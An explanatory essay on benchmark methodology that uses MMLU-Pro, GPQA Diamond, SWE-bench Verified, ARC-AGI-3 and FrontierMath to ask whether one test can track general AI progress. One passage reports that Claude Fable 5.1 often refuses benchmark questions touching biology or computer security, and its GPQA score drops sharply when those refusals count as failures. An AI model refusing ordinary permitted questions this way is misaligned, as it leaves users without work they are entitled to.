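# Can One Benchmark Stand for General AI Progress? Single Tests and Composite Indices

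## Benchmarks, and what it would take for one to stand for general progress

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most benchmarks for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, consist of questions with known answers, and the score is the percentage a model gets right. Newer models tend to score higher than older ones on the same questions, so people often judge the pace of AI progress by charting one benchmark's scores over time. They have often used MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning, for this purpose.

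Benchmarks were first used to measure progress on specific problems. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces them to the late 1980s and to DARPA, the US defence agency that funded much of early AI research. Researchers had promised machine translation and object recognition within months or years, and had not come close to either. DARPA turned from grand claims to concrete problems, with public data and scoring on examples that the programs had not seen. Language-model researchers have since returned to claims about general capability, now based on benchmark scores.

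*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to write a short answer to each problem, and the metric is exact match with the stored answer. Of the 445 language-model benchmarks the paper reviewed, 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the score. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

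### How a model gets a score

GPQA Diamond, for example, is a set of 198 difficult science questions with four options each. The evaluator puts each question into a prompt, a text that tells the model how to answer and in what format. The evaluator then sends the prompt to the model with settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. A short program searches the reply for a letter from A to D and compares it with the answer key. The score is the share of answers that match.

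Each step leaves room for choice. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, compares four public programs for running this test. Each uses a different prompt, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for one of OpenAI's open models, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Repeated runs of a single set-up varied about as much, so chance may account for the whole range. On 198 questions, a score near 77% has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or about 3 percentage points. Some gaps are larger. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs.

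Settings matter more when a model has to act over many steps. On SWE-bench Verified, models repair faults in real software using a scaffold, or harness, which is software that gives the model tools and runs its commands. Switching the scaffold changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%, according to Epoch AI. Computing resources also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment that ran the same Claude model, harness and tasks under different resource limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. Removing the limits raised the success rate by 6 percentage points. Some of the extra resources only prevented crashes, but beyond about three times the specified allowance they also made the test easier, because the model could install large software packages and try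 approaches that tight limits rule out.

The widest spread in scores comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player must discover. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. The twelve scores, listed in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, range from 17.5% to 99.9%. In the Standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it writes, the best score was 62.7%. In the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories, every score was above 96%. More effort did not always help. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning effort set to none and 17.5% with it set to low.

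OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the same public games once the harness retained its reasoning and condensed its history. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but the mechanism is clear, since the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Scores from different harnesses are easy to mix up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* concedes that the outlet's own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

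A score therefore applies to one model run under one setting. When Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, it keeps each model's highest score on each benchmark. This captures the upper end of what the model can do, but it also favours models tested under many settings.

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, put the difficulty into an equation. A model's score on question *i* is

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

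Here θᵢ is the model's true score on the question, s(xᵢ) is the shift caused by the question's phrasing, r(h) is the shift from settings such as temperature, g(c) is the shift from context such as standing instructions, and εᵢ is random error. The dots stand for further shifts. Asking more questions averages out the random error but not r(h) or g(c), because every question in the run shares them.

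### Variance, standardised scores and correlation

Four imaginary models and three imaginary tests are enough to explain the statistics that comparisons between benchmarks rely on.

| | Test A | Test B | Test C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Model 2 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Model 3 | 70 | 24 | 30 |
| Model 4 | 70 | 24 | 50 |

Variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. On test A the mean is 60 and every model is 10 points away from it, so the variance is 100. Its square root, the standard deviation, is 10 points. On test B the mean is 22, the variance 4 and the standard deviation 2.

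A standardised score is the number of standard deviations a result lies above or below the mean. Model 4 has 70 on test A and 24 on test B, and its standardised score is +1 on both. Standardising puts tests with different spreads on a common scale, but it also makes each model's score depend on which other models are in the table. If some stronger models are added, Model 4's standardised score falls even though it answers as many questions correctly as before.

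Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together, on a scale from −1 to +1. It is calculated by multiplying each model's standardised scores on the two tests and averaging the products across models. For tests A and B every product is 1, so the correlation is 1. For A and C the products are 1, −1, −1 and 1, which average to 0, so a model's place on one test doesn't help predict its place on the other. Many studies use Spearman's version, which applies the same calculation to ranks. Neither version measures the size of a gain. The better models lead by 20 points on test A and by 4 on test B, but the two tests still correlate perfectly.

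### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) observes that people outside research care whether a model can do mathematics, because that determines whether it can file their taxes, but nobody outside research really cares whether it passes a given mathematics test. Bean and colleagues give an example of how a test score can fail to reflect mathematical ability. AIME, a school mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score would not predict how well a model handles large numbers, which are difficult for language models.

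Freiesleben and Zezulka treat validity as a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score, because the same AIME score may support a claim about competition problems but not one about calculation. Correlations supply part of the evidence for validity. A valid test should correlate with other tests of the same ability, and much less with tests of different ones. MMLU-Pro is hard to check this way because, as Jo and Wilson point out, a single question may require factual recall, command of language and several kinds of reasoning. A higher total does not show which of these improved.

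### What "general progress" can mean

In its weakest sense, general progress means that newer models score better than older ones on most existing tests. Anyone with the scores can check this by counting the tests on which the newer models do better.

A stronger claim is that scores have risen because one underlying ability has improved. Epoch AI makes a similar assumption in a statistical model that gives each AI model a single capability score, and concedes that the assumption is over-simplified. In the third sense, general progress means that AI does more useful work outside the tests than it did before.

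Test scores, underlying ability and useful work do not necessarily rise together. If developers trained their models on practice material for each popular test in turn, scores would rise nearly everywhere without any improvement in a common ability. An underlying ability could also improve without any increase in useful work, because the systems cost too much or the jobs also required something else. ARC Prize declined to call Astra an artificial general intelligence even with a score of 99.9%, and noted that its games have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals, unlike most of the real world.

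### The argument from one trend

Someone who infers the pace of general progress from one benchmark's trend relies on four premises.

1. **The score measures the ability it names.** Gains that vanish on freshly written questions of the same kind would refute this.
2. **Equal gains in score mean equal gains in ability over the period.** This is false if the step from 80% to 90% takes far more ability than the step from 50% to 60%.
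3. **That ability rises together with other tested abilities.** A run of models that improve on this benchmark and stand still on most others would refute it.
4. **Abilities nobody tested rise too.** A new test of a neglected ability, on which recent models do no better than old ones, would refute it for that ability.

Which of these premises are needed depends on the conclusion. Predicting better scores on most tests requires only that the scores move together, whatever they measure. A claim about how fast an underlying ability is rising requires the first three premises, and a claim about useful work requires all four.

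The premise about untested abilities is hard to examine, because an ability stops being untested as soon as someone builds a test for it. Ord (2026) gives possible examples in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, where he discusses the time horizon, the evaluation organisation METR's measure of AI models by the length of the computer tasks they can complete. He argues that a system could do every kind of task in METR's suite with perfect reliability and still lack creativity or the capacity to keep learning from little data.

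### Ranking models and measuring speed

To rank models, a benchmark only has to give better models higher scores. To measure how fast they improve, it also needs a scale on which equal differences in score represent equal improvements. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies the standard distinction between ordinal and interval scales to AI. An ordinal scale keeps its meaning under any transformation that preserves order, while an interval scale keeps its meaning only under changes of unit and zero point, such as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) adds that the scale of a hidden ability is arbitrary. Some specialists defend a scale based on the odds of a correct answer, but others reply that any order-preserving rescaling of the estimated abilities yields an equally valid model.

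Ord uses chess to show how much the choice of scale affects the apparent speed of progress. Elo ratings are the logarithm of a more basic quantity, playing strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths equals the odds that one beats the other. On the usual scale, a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Suppose three successive programs have ratings of 2000, 2400 and 2800. Their Elo ratings rise steadily by 400 points a step, but their relative strengths are 1, 10 and 100, so the second step is ten times the first. Both scales rank the programs in the same order, and the results of the games cannot settle which scale describes the speed of progress correctly.

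ImageNet, a collection of photographs that programs sort into 1,000 classes, shows the same split in real data. In 2019 researchers rebuilt its test set using the original method. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs but kept their order. The more accurate recent models dropped less, so their lead over older models was larger on the rebuilt set than on the original. When another team allowed each photograph to have several correct labels, the gains from model to model shrank. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which model is better far more securely than claims about error rates.

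Rankings are less reliable when models' scores are close. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) tests a method that predicts a model's missing benchmark scores from the scores it already has. The predictions ranked two models correctly 92.1% of the time when their true scores differed by at least five points, and 88.0% of the time when they differed by at least two. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads under 3 points on coding benchmarks unless the set-ups match.

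Prompt format can also change how models rank. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares its own rankings with those of HELM, an established evaluation project, on 14 shared benchmarks. On ten of them, the average rank correlation was 0.74. On the other four, which required free-form answers to match a label exactly, it was 0.25, probably because HELM's prompts included worked examples. Only three models were common to both, so these figures would change a lot if just two models swapped places. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) finds that a model's rank typically differs by six or seven places between commonsense benchmarks and the practical tasks they might help predict. Its sample includes small models from 2023, and rankings of today's leading systems may carry over better or worse.

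Measuring the speed of AI progress now has a practical use, because Anthropic has tied one of its safety thresholds to a doubling of that speed. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes measuring this by choosing a benchmark that has several years of scores and is still some way from saturation, fitting a trend line to each company's results, and checking whether a new model breaks the trend. A benchmark is saturated when leading models score too close to the maximum for it to separate them. According to the proposal, benchmark scores are imperfect, but nothing else currently gives an objective figure. However, if equal gains in score do not mean equal gains in ability, scores can depart from the trend when the pace of progress has not changed, or stay on it when the pace has doubled.

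## What MMLU-Pro measures and how it has been used to track progress

MMLU-Pro is a set of 12,032 multiple-choice exam questions in 14 subjects, from physics and engineering to law and history. It succeeds an older test, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which no longer distinguished the best models from one another. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in March 2023, and more than a year later most leading models still scored 86% or 87%. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, attributed this plateau to three faults in the older test. With only four options, a model could sometimes find the answer by a shortcut. Most questions required knowledge but little reasoning. Some had a wrong answer in the key, or no right answer.

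### Building the test

Wang and colleagues gave 13,937 MMLU questions to eight small open models and discarded every question that more than four answered correctly. The share removed was 42% overall and ranged from 16% in mathematics to 60% in business. They then added problems from three other sources: a website of science and engineering exercises, TheoremQA (problems that require a theorem) and SciBench (questions from college science exams). In the finished test, 57% of the questions come from MMLU, 34% from the website and about 9% from the other two collections.

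GPT-4-Turbo wrote the extra wrong options that took the questions from four choices to ten. Human experts checked the answer key and removed questions that needed a picture or did not suit the format. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro then searched for correct options that the key counted as wrong, and experts reviewed what it found. Among the MMLU questions alone, they found 1,953 such errors and 350 wrong answers in the key. After experts deleted the faulty options, 83% of the questions still had ten choices, and the average was 9.47.

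A simple physics question in MMLU-Pro describes a microwave oven that runs on 120 volts and draws 2 amps, and asks how fast it uses energy. The ten options range from 10 to 480 watts. The model has to recall that power is voltage times current, multiply to get 240 watts, and give the matching letter. Other questions take more steps, such as finding the focal length of a lens after it moves from air into water. On that question, GPT-4o used the wrong formula and calculated 26.5 inches, which was not an option, so it chose the nearest one, 25.2 inches. The right answer was 35.2 inches.

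The standard prompt gives the model five worked examples from the same subject and an instruction to think step by step before answering. Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's score from 53.5% to 72.6% on MMLU-Pro but only from 87.2% to 88.7% on MMLU, where it lowered some smaller models' scores. MMLU-Pro scores also depend less on the wording of the prompt. Across 24 reasonable prompts, a model's score typically varied by about 2 points on MMLU-Pro and by 4 to 5 points on MMLU.

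Wang and colleagues acknowledge two limits of MMLU-Pro. Its multiple-choice questions may not capture depth of understanding or creativity as well as open-ended answers do, and it contains only text, so it does not test how models handle images or sound.

### Scores in 2024 and 2026

GPT-4o led the first published results with 72.6%, nine points ahead of GPT-4-Turbo. Vals AI, a company that tests models independently, has since measured Anthropic's newest Fable model at 92.38%, give or take 0.27 points, the best of the 138 results listed in its *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). The previous version scored 91.50% in June (Vals AI, *Claude Fable 5*, 2026). The top eight models score between 90.1% and 92.4% in a ranking by AnotherWrapper (2026), a site that compares models' scores and prices. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MMLU-Pro* page, part of a database of benchmark results, lists the test as saturated.

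The top score includes answers from more than one model. Claude Fable 5.1 often refuses questions that touch on biology or computer security, and Vals AI sent the refused questions to two other Claude models. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, the science test described earlier, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. Vals AI gives corrected figures for several of Fable 5.1's other results but not for MMLU-Pro. The effect there may be smaller, since law, history and economics questions should seldom provoke a refusal.

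### Why a study of 809 models used one benchmark

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) used MMLU-Pro in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* to study how much of models' improvement came from more training compute (the calculations done during training) and how much came from better techniques. Their data cover 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025.

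Mertens and colleagues chose MMLU-Pro because it offered the most comparable scores across sources. Most of their data come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, on which Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, tested thousands of models the same way. Hugging Face had adopted MMLU-Pro when it moved the leaderboard to harder tests. According to the article *Challenging Human-Level Models*, MMLU-Pro scores also correlated well with results from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers. The Open LLM Leaderboard left out closed models, which can't be downloaded, and several of the largest open ones. Mertens and colleagues filled many of these gaps from the leaderboard run by TIGER Lab, the group behind MMLU-Pro, which added 87 models. Their scores came either from tests in the same five-example format or from the models' developers.

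Their second choice of test was MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems. Hugging Face gave models four worked examples on this test, while Epoch AI, the source for the missing models, gave none, so differences between open and closed models could partly reflect the prompt. A composite of several benchmarks would have needed comparable scores on every test in it. For a comparison across hundreds of models, one well-covered test can therefore be better than a broader measure with uneven data, provided that the conclusions don't depend on which test is used.

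### Separating compute from technique

Mertens and colleagues first adjusted each score for guessing, so that 0 stands for chance and 1 for a perfect result. They then converted the adjusted score *y* to a logit, the logarithm of the score divided by its shortfall from 1, and fitted this equation:

ln(yᵢ / (1 − yᵢ)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(cᵢ) + δₜ + νⱼ + εᵢ

Here cᵢ is the model's training compute, δₜ is an effect shared by all models released in the same period, νⱼ is an effect shared by all models from the same developer, and εᵢ is whatever remains. There are three periods, each lasting nine months to a year. The study uses δₜ to measure techniques that spread through the whole field and νⱼ to measure a company's private know-how, the "secret sauce" of the title. Training compute is six times the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) times the number of tokens (the pieces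 of text it learns from).

The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times as much compute raises the logit by 0.79. That would raise a model's adjusted score from 50% to about 69%, or from 80% to about 90%.

The equation also converts better technique into an equivalent increase in compute. Models from the last period had logits 0.692 higher than models from the first with the same compute and developer. Dividing 0.692 by the unrounded slope, 0.789, gives 0.877, and 10 to the power 0.877 is 7.5, so shared progress had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. The midpoints of the two periods are about 19 months apart, which makes this equivalent to doubling compute roughly every seven months.

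To explain progress at the frontier, the study compares the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Their adjusted scores were 30.2% and 84.6%, and GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute. The logit of the adjusted score rose by 2.5. Compute contributed +2.9, shared progress +0.7 and developer effects +0.3, while a model-specific effect of −1.3 means that GPT-4.5 did worse than expected from its size and developer. The study attributes 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance to scale, and 88% of GPT-4.5's.

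Technique mattered more for small models. In early 2023, the smallest model from a major developer to reach an adjusted score of 15% was Google's Flan-UL2. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later reached that score with one-fiftieth of the compute. Across all 809 models, compute accounts for 32% of the variation in scores and developer for 14%, but compute, period and developer together leave 47% unexplained. Among models from the ten main developers, those at the 90th percentile of this unexplained variation used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

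### How firm the estimates are

The 7.5-fold figure depends heavily on which models are in the sample. With only the 122 models from major developers, the published coefficients imply a gain of about 2.2-fold, and the estimate is uncertain enough to be consistent with no gain. For the larger half of those models, the implied gain is about 50-fold. Even in the full sample, all of the shared gain appears between the first and second periods, and none between the second and third. The figure is a rough average over two and a half years and cannot show whether progress was speeding up or slowing down.

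The result for scale at the frontier is more robust, although its size also varies. Among the larger models from major developers, a tenfold increase in compute raised the logit by 0.47, compared with 0.79 in the full sample. At the lower rate, the 5,000-fold growth in compute would explain about 1.7 points of the 2.5-point rise, which is still most of it but no longer all.

The 809 models also provide less independent evidence than 809 unrelated models would, because many are modified versions of the same original models. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, 770 of the models are based on 211 originals. A modified version is usually assigned its original's token count, so its compute differs little from that of other versions of the same original.

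Compute figures for large closed models are uncertain because developers rarely publish the information behind them. Mertens and colleagues took estimates for 16 of these models from LifeArchitect.ai and describe the estimates as substantially uncertain. When they left these models out, DeepSeek V3 replaced GPT-4.5 as the best model of the last period. Compute still contributed most to the gain, at +1.5 compared with +0.7 for shared progress. But the published breakdown for this pair contains an error. Its parts add up to 1.2, the scores imply a rise of 1.8, and the table gives 2.5. The breakdown is therefore better evidence that compute contributed most than of how large its share was.

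The study leaves out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because these models do much of their work while answering and the data include only training compute. When they were included, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, although scale remained the largest factor. The omission limits what the study can explain about today's leading models. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, scored 92.38% at its maximum effort setting.

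The choice of test may also influence the developer effects. Microsoft appears to use compute 60 times as efficiently as small developers, and DeepSeek only 2.3 times. Wang and colleagues noticed that Microsoft's small Phi models did exceptionally well on MMLU-Pro, and suggested that the reason might be training on high-quality educational text and code. Such training would help most on a test made of exam questions. Some of Microsoft's apparent efficiency may therefore come from good preparation for this kind of test, and could shrink on a different kind.

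### The same analysis on a mathematics test

Mertens and colleagues repeated the whole analysis on MATH Level 5, with 785 models.

| Result | MMLU-Pro | MATH Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from shared progress, in equivalent compute | 7.5-fold | 11-fold |
| Efficiency gap between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles | 41-fold | 186-fold |
| Scale's share of the best model's performance, first period | 77% | 75% |
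| Scale's share of the best model's performance, last period | 88% | 73% |

On both tests, compute remains the main source of performance at the frontier, and there is also shared technical progress and a large difference in efficiency between individual models. The claim that the frontier became more dependent on scale does not hold on both tests, because scale's share fell slightly on MATH Level 5. The figure for the speed of shared progress also varies. An 11-fold gain over the same 19 months means a doubling in under six months instead of about seven.

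Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers worked specifically on mathematics, which would explain both the faster progress and the wider gap between models. If so, an efficiency gain measured on one test depends partly on that test's subject. The rerun is also a weak check, because the two tests are similar. Both consist of written problems with definite answers, and 1,351 of MMLU-Pro's questions are about mathematics. Agreement between them is little evidence that the results would hold for software repair or other long tasks with tools.

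### Recall and reasoning in one total

Using MMLU-Pro to measure progress assumes that its total score tracks a specific ability. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) challenge this assumption for the older MMLU, arguing that its total score mixes factual recall with reasoning and gives more weight to recall.

They analysed about 14 million answers, from 1,000 open models on 14,042 questions. An item response model, which predicts the chance of a right answer from the model's ability and the question's characteristics, gave them a difficulty for each question:

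P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

In this formula, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. Paquin and Jain then used MMLU's subject list to divide the questions into science and mathematics (22%) and everything else (78%). They expected the first group to need more reasoning and the second more recall, but they concede the division is imperfect. For example, college biology requires a lot of memory, and formal logic is in the non-science group.

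If the two groups measured exactly the same ability, models' abilities on them would have a correlation of 1. The estimated correlation was 0.965, and a separate calculation with equal numbers of questions gave 0.977. Paquin and Jain emphasise that both figures are below 1, but for tracking overall progress it matters more that both are very close to 1. A statistical model with two abilities predicted held-out answers only slightly better than a model with one. The improvement was 244 units of log-likelihood across 703,696 answers, or about 0.0003 per answer.

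Their second analysis examined what makes questions hard. A program measured nine features of each question's text, including the length of its chain of logical steps, the complexity of its sentences and its density of names. A higher density of names made science questions harder but had no effect elsewhere. Of the nine differences between the groups, only this one held up under the strictest statistical checks. The feature designed to capture reasoning depth had almost the same effect on difficulty in both groups, 0.060 in science and 0.062 elsewhere, which counts somewhat against the claim that one group tests reasoning and the other recall. Together, the nine features explained less than 4% of the variation in difficulty across the whole test.

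For people choosing models, the practical argument is that 11 of the 50 models with the best MMLU totals (22%) fall outside the top 50 on science questions, while only 4 fall outside it on non-science questions. Much of this would happen with any shorter test. When Paquin and Jain drew the same number of questions at random, 14.4% of the models dropped out of the top 50, and when they drew random groups of whole subjects, 22.4% did. The audit shows that MMLU measures at least two slightly different abilities, but not that the total mainly measures recall.

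### What carries over to MMLU-Pro

Paquin and Jain's figures do not apply to MMLU-Pro, and they leave auditing it to future work. The mix of subjects is different, with science, engineering, mathematics and computing making up about 49% of MMLU-Pro, compared with 22% for MMLU's science group. GPT-4o also gains 19 points from step-by-step reasoning, which is direct evidence that MMLU-Pro depends much more on reasoning than MMLU did.

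Like MMLU, MMLU-Pro tests a mixture of abilities. More than half of its questions come from MMLU, including every question in law, health, history and philosophy. When experts examined 120 of GPT-4o's mistakes on it, they attributed 39% to faulty reasoning and 35% to missing knowledge. Paquin and Jain point out that filtering out easy questions makes a test harder without separating the abilities it measures.

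Scores by subject, from Wang and colleagues, show how much one total can conceal:

| Model | Total | Mathematics | History | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 37.5% | 26.8% | 45.9% | 28.6% |
| InternMath-20B-Plus | 37.1% | 56.1% | 20.5% | 15.2% |
| GPT-4o | 72.6% | 76.1% | 70.1% | 51.0% |

Llama 2 70B and InternMath-20B-Plus have almost the same overall score on MMLU-Pro, yet InternMath scores twice as high in mathematics and less than half as high in history. This is an extreme case because InternMath specializes in mathematics, but general models have also improved unevenly across subjects. GPT-4o outscores Llama 2 70B by 49 points in mathematics, 24 in history and 22 in law.

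A rising MMLU-Pro total is good evidence that models have become better at academic questions, but the total combines several abilities, and equal gains in points do not necessarily represent equal gains in ability. Separate trends for each subject would reveal more, but a gap between subjects may partly reflect who wrote the questions. For example, all the law questions come from MMLU, while 93% of the engineering questions come from an exercise website.

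## How a score with a floor and a ceiling distorts a trend

Near 0% and 100%, equal gains in score do not mean equal gains in ability, because the score cannot go past either limit. A model that answers 95% of the questions correctly can gain at most 5 more points, however much it improves.

### The logistic curve

The curve that Paquin and Jain fitted to answers on single questions can also describe a model's score on a whole test. It is called the logistic curve, and it is flat at both ends and steep in the middle:

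score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty and a is the slope. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Epoch AI fits this curve to many benchmarks at once and treats the slope as a measure of how much a test's problems vary in difficulty. If the problems are about equally hard, the slope is steep, and scores rise from very low to very high over a small range of ability. A mixture of easy and hard problems makes scores rise more gradually.

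Suppose a test has a slope of 0.2 and a difficulty of 145, and four successive models each improve on the last by 10 units of ability.

| Ability | a(C − D) | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | −3 | 4.7% | |
| 140 | −1 | 26.9% | 22.2 |
| 150 | 1 | 73.1% | 46.2 |
| 160 | 3 | 95.3% | 22.2 |

Ability rises steadily, but on a chart of the scores the rate of progress doubles and then halves. Someone would report an acceleration after seeing only the first three models, or a slowdown after seeing only the last three.

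Converting the scores to logits undoes the curve and gives −3, −1, 1 and 3, so the steps are equal again. On this scale, a gain from 98% to 99% is about 18 times as large as a gain from 50% to 51%.

Epoch AI's results on a set of mock AIME problems, modelled on the school mathematics competition, show how large the distortion can be. GPT-4 scored 1% in March 2023, GPT-4 Turbo 7% in April 2024, o1 73% in December 2024 and GPT-5 87% in August 2025, the last two at medium reasoning effort. Progress between GPT-4 Turbo and o1 was 17 times as fast as between GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo when measured in percentage points per month, but just under three times as fast when measured in logits per month. Some acceleration is plausible, because o1 was one of the first reasoning models.

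The early part of this trend is imprecise even in logits. A published score of 1% could have been rounded from anything between 0.5% and 1.5%, a range of 1.1 logits, which is more than half the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo. Also, equal steps in logits represent equal steps in ability only if the logistic curve describes the test correctly.

### Guessing floors and error ceilings

The plain logit assumes that a model with no relevant ability scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100%. Multiple-choice tests have a higher floor, because guessing earns some marks. Tests with mistakes in the answer key have a lower ceiling. If the floor is g and the ceiling is u, the curve becomes

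score = g + (u − g) / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

and the corrected logit is ln((score − g) / (u − score)).

GPQA Diamond has four options per question, so the guessing floor is 25%. On the plain logit scale, a rise from 30% to 40% is a gain of 0.44. After correction for guessing, the gain is 1.25, nearly three times as large. But the floor is not exact. According to Epoch AI, three older models scored between 13% and 15% because they often gave answers in the wrong format and received no credit. The corrected logit is undefined for these models, since it would require the logarithm of a negative number. Guessing can also yield more than 25%, since a model that can rule out two wrong options guesses correctly half the time.

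Mistakes in the answer key matter most for strong models. Take the test in the example above and suppose that a model always loses the mark on a faulty question, even when its answer is right. The ability implied by a given score then depends on how many questions are faulty:

| Share of faulty questions | Ability implied by a score of 50% | Ability implied by a score of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 145.0 | 156.0 |
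| 2% | 145.2 | 157.1 |
| 5% | 145.5 | 159.5 |
| 8% | 145.9 | 164.0 |

If 8% of the questions are faulty, a model that scores 90% has missed only 2 of every 92 valid questions. The ability implied by its score is 8 units higher than it would be if the answer key had no errors. For a model that scores 50%, the difference is less than one unit.

### Errors in FrontierMath

Real benchmarks can contain far more errors than this. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, with research-level problems in its top tier, Tier 4. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released a corrected version in June. The change log in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

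Some errors had lowered models' scores even though their work was correct. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a public problem with a mistake in its wording. Several models had correctly solved the problem as written instead of the one its author intended. In another case, the grading program had an error, and Epoch AI had to raise the scores of five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2.

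Flawed questions can cause weaker models to rank above stronger ones, as Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* warns. This hardly happened on FrontierMath, where the corrected version gives similar rankings but higher scores across the board, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The errors therefore had little effect on comparisons between models, but much more on estimates of how close models were to solving the whole set. In October 2025, an article listed in Epoch AI's *AI in math* estimated that less than 70% of FrontierMath was within reach of the models of the time, which had solved 57% of the problems at least once. Some of the remaining problems were probably faulty, so even a more capable model could not have scored on them.

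### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

On SWE-bench Verified, a model sees a description of each bug but not the tests that check its fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked the flaws they reported.

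The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need. For example, one problem involves changing a program that draws diagrams of code, and its tests fail every solution that lacks a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features outside the description. The tests for one such problem cover three bugs in a mathematics library, only one of which is in the description.

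About 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark, are faulty. If no correct repair could pass them, the ceiling would be 83.6%. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, which OpenAI described as a slowdown. That is a gain of 0.35 logits with a ceiling of 100%, but 1.25 logits with a ceiling of 83.6%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed", though Epoch AI had earlier estimated that only 5% to 10% of its problems had errors. If 5% were impossible to pass, the ceiling would be 95% and the gain would be 0.43 logits.

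The true ceiling is hard to determine because some of the faulty problems are extremely difficult but not impossible. A model can also pass an unfair test if it has memorized the original fix. The scores alone therefore cannot show whether progress on SWE-bench Verified slowed.

### How common saturation is

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks. They took most of their candidates from 61 reports by major AI developers and from widely cited papers, then kept those with clear scoring rules and enough recent results. For each benchmark they compared the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

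R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. The index S is close to 1 when the gap between first and fifth place is small compared with SE, and close to 0 when the gap is large. Akhtar and colleagues count a benchmark as saturated when S is at least 0.7, which means a gap of less than 0.6 standard errors. By this rule, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated, 14 of them with an S of 0.9 or more.

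Of the benchmarks more than five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those released in the previous two years. This difference is not statistically significant on its own, but age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects in an analysis that included format, language and other features. Part of the effect of question count comes from the formula, because more questions reduce the standard error, which lowers the index.

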